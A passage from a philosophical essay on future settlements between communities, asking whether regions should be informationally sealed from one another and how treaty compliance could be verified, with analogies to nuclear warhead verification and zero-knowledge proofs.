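But if A had never existed, nobody would object to the ceremony, while the captives would be just as miserable. The captives' wish to leave is a preference about their own lives, so even a settlement that adopted Dworkin's filter would count it. A can report their suffering and argue for them without asking anyone to count its own displeasure.

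A may also argue that the ceremony is wrong in itself, which is the option Feinberg's dilemma leaves to people who don't rely on their own offence. Dworkin would not accept this as grounds for a ban, because he thought nobody should lose a liberty because their way of life is held to be inherently degrading. If A thinks some ways of life are degrading, it will reasonably suspect that the filter is biased towards B. Someone who wants to protect the ceremony has to defend Dworkin's position as a moral view, since A has no reason to accept it as neutral.

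Compensation also works differently in the two cases. If B offers A more galaxies in return for tolerating the ceremony, and A accepts, the only party with a complaint has agreed. If A accepts galaxies in return for tolerating the prison, the captives get nothing and still want to leave, and A has no authority to give up their objection for them.

Parfit imagined someone who injects you with an addictive drug and supplies it for life. Every morning you wake with an intense desire for another dose, which you satisfy at once. Neither the desire nor the dose is pleasant or painful. If we judge your life by adding up your fulfilled desires, it looks better with the addiction than it did before. Parfit thought this was plainly wrong, and suggested asking instead what you would prefer for your life as a whole.

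B could likewise fill its region with people raised or designed to want whatever B gives them. Their daily satisfaction wouldn't show that they had no complaint. One would have to ask whether they would choose such a life if they understood the alternatives, which is close to Harsanyi's test of informed preferences. Young children and animals can't answer that question even in principle, but an animal in pain at least wants the pain to stop. The portrait burners might well pass the test, so a settlement shouldn't treat them as victims just because A can't imagine wanting to live as they do.

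The captives have the strongest claim in this example but cannot refuse the treaty. A can refuse it, which would protect them, but A's own claim is much weaker, and B might be able to win A's consent with a gift. In the earlier numbers, B gains 8 points from the prison, A loses 6 and the captives lose 12. If B gives A something they both value at 7 points, A and B each end up one point better off than if B had closed the prison, while the captives still lose 12.

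## What it takes to keep regions informationally sealed

So far, B has offered a seal to answer A's objection. A community could also want a seal for its own benefit, even if it expects to keep objecting to what its neighbours do. *Stratified Utopia*, which keeps ordinary life near Earth and puts stranger ways of living further out, requires firewalls that block information from the outer regions to the inner ones. The essay claims three benefits for these firewalls, all concerning life in the inner regions.

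### What the firewalls protect

One benefit of sealing regions is that each keeps its own character, or "genre". People in the inner regions want a recognisably human life, and the concern in the essay is that news from further out would turn it into science fiction. This is plausible, because knowing about an alternative can change what a person is doing. On the innermost level people live for decades, and two levels out they live for centuries. Once someone on the innermost level hears of the longer lives, growing old at home becomes a decision, which she may have to defend to her children.

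The firewalls are also meant to preserve meaning. The essay argues that people would find it hard to care about ordinary concerns if they knew about cosmic-scale projects. A woman who has spent thirty years on a mathematical proof might learn that minds in another region finished it before she was born. She might still enjoy the work, but she could no longer hope to discover something new. Simpler pleasures may need less protection. The author says the part of him that values weekend parties wouldn't care if the universe were ten times larger, though he doubts that this sort of introspection is reliable.

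Finally, firewalls prevent outside influence. Beings in distant galaxies might offer trades, present arguments, or just broadcast their existence, and any of these could change what people value. Being free to refuse may not be enough protection. *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* answers a similar argument with an example from when Scott Alexander was on a diet and his colleagues kept leaving open boxes of donuts in the doctors' lounge. He was free to refuse them, but he knew he would eat some. Forethought suggests a more extreme possibility, that some ideas may be so potent that merely considering them makes a person likely to adopt them and unlikely to change her mind again. Nobody could safely weigh such an idea before deciding, so a community would have to keep it from reaching its members at all.

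A firewall might also keep the bargain between regions stable. The essay's division works because people with ordinary values want nearby resources, but the essay warns that conversations with superintelligent AIs might lead these people to care about distant galaxies too. Preventing those conversations would benefit the outer regions, which hold nearly all the resources, because nobody who had changed their mind would challenge their share. But people in the inner regions might then be content with their own share only because they never had the chance to reconsider it.

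### One direction or both

The firewalls are one-way, so people further out may still look in. Someone who moves outward because she can't bear the suffering of Earth's wild animals could keep watching them. If seeing them is what distresses her, she also needs a firewall that blocks her view inward.

A one-way seal lets outsiders discover a disaster in an inner region, but makes it hard for them to help without being detected. If they end a plague overnight, the region's scientists will want to know why it vanished. The outsiders must therefore either let people die or make the rescue look like luck. If neither side can observe the other, outsiders never learn of the plague and do not face this choice, but the sick still get no help from them.

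A one-way seal also gives one side a great deal of power, because B could know everything about A while A didn't know that B existed. Two communities with similar bargaining power would probably insist on sealing both directions or neither.

### What the seal has to block

Distance alone can block A's view of B if B settles beyond A's cosmic horizon. A nearer region is harder to hide. If B encloses its stars to collect their energy, A's astronomers will see them go dark, so either B would have to limit its engineering or someone would have to censor what A's telescopes show.

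A sealed region needs to filter messages. Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, imagines digital borders where AI screens all incoming information. He also points out that migrants bring their culture with them, and that fear of this could lead a state to admit nobody. Under a one-way seal, A's members could still move to B if they never came back or wrote home. Under mutual non-observation, they would bring B news of A, so they couldn't move unless they forgot A on the way.

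Inference is harder to stop. In an earlier example, B's request for a seal raised A's credence in the practice from 0.5 to 0.75. The treaty can avoid this by sealing every region automatically. The seal around B then has a probability of 1 whether or not B means to carry on the practice, so A's credence stays at 0.5.

Other terms of the treaty can still reveal information about B. If A receives extra galaxies for tolerating B's customs, A's descendants may wonder what those customs were. A list of forbidden practices suggests that somebody wanted to do each of them. The treaty could avoid details and allow each region to live as it likes, but A's descendants might then imagine something worse than the truth.

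### Who has to forget

*Stratified Utopia* doesn't explain how the first generation in the inner regions would become ignorant. A's founders negotiated the treaty, so they know what they agreed to. They must either forget it or keep it from their children.

Founders can consent in advance to forgetting the treaty between their communities. Once they have forgotten it, they can't withdraw their consent, complain about a breach or notice that someone has changed the terms, so someone else has to remember the treaty for them.

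Keeping quiet doesn't require altering the founders' minds, but it takes a lot of discipline. If there are a million founders, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of ever telling a child something convincing, then on average ten will, and the chance that none does is about 1 in 22,000. Silence could still work eventually, because a story nobody can confirm may turn into a legend. The founders' great-grandchildren might take it about as seriously as we take Atlantis.

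Keeping silent about the other communities also tends to require lying. If a child asks whether anyone lives beyond the sky, a founder who answers "nobody knows" is deceiving her. When she grows up and tells her own children the same thing, she will believe it. Most of the deliberate lying therefore happens in the first generation, though someone also has to write history books that leave out the treaty.

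The founders could instead tell their descendants that other regions exist, that the founders agreed not to look at them, and that they can choose to open a record. This would weaken the first two benefits of the firewall, since people would know that others lived differently. But it would still keep out dangerous arguments, and nobody would have to lie.

### Keys and leaks

Whoever runs the filter has to know what it is meant to keep out. If A's own officials run it, some people in A know what is being hidden. If B runs it, B decides what A hears about B. An outside authority or an AI might be more neutral, and Forethought suggests that superintelligence could make contracts iron-clad. A contract could require the operator to lift the filter if A were in physical danger or if A's members voted to lift it, but they could hold that vote only if they knew the filter existed.

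Small risks of a leak add up over a long period. A seal with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each year has about a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years, a 37% chance of lasting ten thousand, and almost no chance of lasting a million. A seal would need an annual risk of about 7 in 10 million to have an even chance of lasting a million years.

After a leak, the keyholder could let the news spread, deny it, or try to erase it from people's memories. A denial would deceive people who had only been uninformed before, and if they see through it, they will doubt everything else the keyholder has told them. Erasing memories needs consent, which the founders could give for themselves but not for people born later. The keyholder could also keep the news from others by moving everyone who had heard it to an outer region, but that would exile people for finding something out.

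A leak is bad for an objector with a belief-based preference, and perhaps worse after a few centuries, when the practice would shock people who had never got used to it. An objector who cares only about the practice itself loses nothing from the leak, because the practice was going on anyway. She may welcome the news if she can still do something about the practice.

### How secrecy gets in the way of checking

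Sealing a region to hide its practices also hides breaches of the treaty. Suppose the treaty seals B's region and forbids B to keep captives. A cannot be sure that B is complying, and B has less reason to comply. If B gains 8 points from keeping captives, a 10-point penalty deters it only if A has more than an 80% chance of finding out. If the chance is 10%, the penalty has to exceed 80 points, and if A can never find out, no penalty is large enough.

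In *Verification Challenges*, Acton (2011) argues that even imperfect verification may deter violations if the response to them is swift, certain and effective. But if B is billions of light years away, A may be unable to respond at all.

A also loses the chance to change B's mind. Ramsahoye notes that isolation can preserve local values for thousands of years, and mentions widow burning in India, which the British East India Company banned. The ban was coercion rather than persuasion, but an informational seal would have prevented both.

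Nuclear arms control involves a similar conflict between secrecy and checking. Inspectors want to confirm that an object is a real warhead before its owner dismantles it, but the owner doesn't want them to learn how it works. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is partly why treaties between Washington and Moscow have concentrated on missiles and bombers rather than warheads. New START, which expired in February 2026, didn't count warheads in storage.

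### A monitor that reports only compliance

One proposed solution is an information barrier, an instrument that measures the warhead in detail but shows the inspector only a green or red light. Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that both sides have to trust it, since the owner must be sure it reveals nothing else and the inspector must be sure the light is genuine. In a settlement, a monitor could watch the whole of B's region and tell A only whether B was keeping the treaty.

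Even a small device is hard to trust in this way. Kowitt and colleagues note that an information barrier is likely to contain chips with millions of components too small for X-ray imaging to resolve, so inspectors can't rule out a hidden function. They built an alternative from about 500 ordinary analogue parts, which both sides could examine one by one. It counts only the neutrons that arrive within agreed time windows, and the raw signal passes through only 15 parts. But they warn that someone could still swap in a doctored part during manufacture or shipping. A monitor that could recognise captivity anywhere in B's galaxies would be far more complicated.

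Repeated checks can make up for an unreliable monitor but not for a corrupt one. Suppose A thinks there is a 20% chance that B is breaking the treaty, and a monitor shows A a green light whenever an inspection finds no breach. Each inspection has an independent 10% chance of missing a breach and never gives a false alarm. One green light reduces A's estimate to about 2.4%, and three reduce it to about 0.025%. But if A also thinks there is a 5% chance that B has rigged the light to stay green, no number of green lights will bring the estimate below about 1.2%.

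The light also leaks a little information. A learns from a red light that something is wrong, and A's descendants learn even from a green light labelled "no captives" that someone once worried about captives. A single light for the whole treaty would reveal less, but B could misuse it. *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a review by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues for Sandia National Laboratories, notes that a country might deliberately fail a warhead test as a threat or to keep others guessing. B could similarly turn the light red just to upset A.

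### Proving something without revealing it

Glaser and colleagues wanted to avoid measuring the secret. They borrowed an idea from cryptography, the zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In their illustration, Alice wants to prove to Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, putting the same random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob chooses nine pairs and checks them. Alice then pours one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the totals. If they match, he can be fairly confident that the bags did too, but he can't tell how many marbles the bags held because he doesn't know how many were already in the buckets.

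The three authors published a version for warheads in 2014. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested its main elements. It works as follows:

1. The owner prepares sets of neutron detectors and preloads each with the complement of the image that a genuine warhead would produce.
2. The inspector randomly chooses which set to use with a trusted reference warhead and which to use with each other item.
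3. A neutron beam passes through each item and adds the item's image to the preloaded one.
4. If the item matches the reference, every detector shows about the same total, as if nothing had stood in the beam.

Suppose a detector would record 1,200 counts with nothing in the way and 700 behind a genuine warhead. The owner preloads it with 500 counts, so a genuine warhead brings the total to 1,200. A different object usually gives a different total. The owner could try to preload a set of detectors to suit a fake, but can't be sure the inspector will use that set with the fake.

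Philippe and colleagues put the chance of successful cheating at no more than 19% when there are ten items and a mismatched item and detector set have a 10% chance of passing the test. Repeating the test lowers that chance further. They used blocks of aluminium and steel instead of warheads, and could tell altered arrangements from matching ones. The test protects the owner's secrets only if the owner is honest, because a mismatch leaves part of the image visible. The researchers suggest that this risk may discourage cheating.

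A successful test shows that the items match one another, but not that they are warheads. Marleau and colleagues point out that they could all be equivalent to an empty container. The inspector therefore needs a reference warhead she can trust. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) suggests getting one by making an unannounced visit to a randomly chosen launch site and taking a warhead from a missile on active duty.

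The test also cannot reveal warheads that the owner never presents. Acton considers hidden stocks the biggest challenge in verifying disarmament, because warheads are small, easy to move and easy to shield.

A settlement would face both problems. There is no reference region to compare B's with, since two communities could both keep the treaty and have nothing else in common. B might do better with digital proofs. Marleau and colleagues say that zero-knowledge methods can confirm the result of any computation, though doing so takes a lot of computation. B could record everything that happened in its region, run a program that searched the records for captives, and prove to A that the program had found none, without showing A the records. But the proof would cover only the records, and B could keep its captives where nothing recorded them.

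The assurance would also be hard to pass on. In the cryptographic version, a transcript can't convince an outsider, because the person holding it could have made it up. A's founders couldn't reassure their descendants with a file of old proofs, so B would have to keep proving its compliance for as long as the treaty lasted.

A could instead reserve the right to inspect B's region whenever it became suspicious. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a provision like this, but Acton reports that no state used it in the treaty's first 14 years, even though some accused others of cheating. States feared retaliatory requests and the embarrassment of finding nothing. He adds that inspections are only as useful as the information that guides them. A would have very little information about a sealed region.

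B could also volunteer to be more open. *Projects on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* describes a 2025 United Nations report by Tamara Patton and Pavel Podvig on "demonstrative verification", in which a state uses open data, and perhaps independent observers, to prove its compliance to the world. This would require B to give up part of the seal. An objector with a purely state-based preference wouldn't mind, since the seal was never any use to her.

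Even a perfect monitor helps this objector only if the treaty forbids the practice. If the treaty allows it, the monitor shows no breach while the practice continues, and she still loses 6 points. If the treaty forbids it but B would still have a 20% chance of continuing it without a monitor, the ban alone cuts her expected loss by 4.8 points, to 1.2. A monitor that deterred every breach would eliminate the remaining 1.2 points.

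### People who never agreed to the seal

The founders of a sealed community can agree to live in ignorance of other communities, but their descendants can't agree to something they have never heard of. Nobody chooses the society they are born into, but most people can find out how others live and judge their own society by comparison, which a seal prevents.

Mill thought outsiders should leave an isolated community alone, even if they disliked its customs, as long as it committed no aggression against other nations and allowed dissatisfied members "perfect freedom of departure." He set these conditions in a passage on the Mormons, reproduced in *Mill's "Harm Principle"*. A sealed community could let its members leave and still fail the second condition in practice if they didn't know there was anywhere to go.

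Writers on religious and cultural minorities have debated how much a community must do to make leaving possible. *The Right to Reasonable Exit and a Religious Education for Moderate Autonomy* (2006) proposes an education that gives students a reasonable ability to leave, without requiring them to choose all their beliefs rationally. *Exit Rights and Entrance Paths* argues that a narrow right to leave should come with paths into the wider society, and that policy should address adults rather than children.

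A could follow this advice by telling its members, when they grow up, that other regions exist and that they may move to one. But within a generation every adult would know about the outside, so A can't offer a usable exit and also keep its members completely ignorant. If it withheld the details, people would have to leave without knowing what they were choosing. Those who stayed couldn't learn from those who left, because no letters could come back.

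Ramsahoye accepts that a world of sealed communities would be moderately good if every community were good and everyone already lived in the one they wanted, even though no one could leave. He also warns that states might eventually manufacture members who never want to leave. A section of his essay by Aaron Aggarwal describes a "symmetry problem", in which the shields that protect a culture also trap its members, suppress dissent and block moral learning. Aggarwal thinks the outcome depends on whether defences can be selective. A selective filter might stop the irresistible ideas Forethought describes but let through the news that people elsewhere live for centuries, though someone would have to decide which arguments were dangerous and not merely unwelcome.

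An exit would help B's captives even more than A's dissenters. In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism*, anyone can ask for a free ticket out at a UniGov embassy, and UniGov burns the city of any community that tries to stop them. If the captives could reach such an embassy, B would soon have no captives. A might do more for them by insisting on embassies than by asking for a green light. Someone other than B would have to run the embassies, and UniGov would need to know enough about B to notice if anyone kept people out.

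### Lives that the firewall makes worse

*Stratified Utopia* admits that, by most standards of welfare, people in the inner regions would have worse lives than people further out. It says this arrangement sacrifices their welfare for values such as tradition and freedom, and seems unjust. A commenter asked whether someone who wanted to live forever would have to leave Earth, and was told that this seemed a plausible bargain. But a person behind a firewall who wanted to live forever wouldn't know that leaving would help.

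The essay's remedy is to have anyone who dies in one of the seven innermost regions continue living further out, physically or as an upload, if they would endorse this on reflection. People who believe that death should be final would stay dead. Alternatively, a person could be copied at several points in life, with one copy staying and another moving outward.

Moving dying people to an outer region would greatly reduce the inequality between whole lives. If someone spends 80 years in the innermost region and then 10,000 years further out, the worse part is less than 1% of her life. But someone would have to watch the inner regions closely enough to know who is dying and to guess what they would want, since nobody may ask them. The remedy is therefore incompatible with mutual non-observation. Copying people does less for fairness, because the copy who stays behind still has the worse life.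 And anyone who doubts that an upload of her would be her may not think that she has gained anything.

A long life afterwards doesn't undo what happened before, either. Life in the innermost region is much like life today, so children there would presumably still die of diseases that people further out could cure. A girl who died at six might wake up healthy in another region while her parents mourned her for forty years, and nobody could tell them she was alive without breaching the firewall. This shouldn't happen in the best future, according to the essay's own Nothing-To-Mourn Principle.
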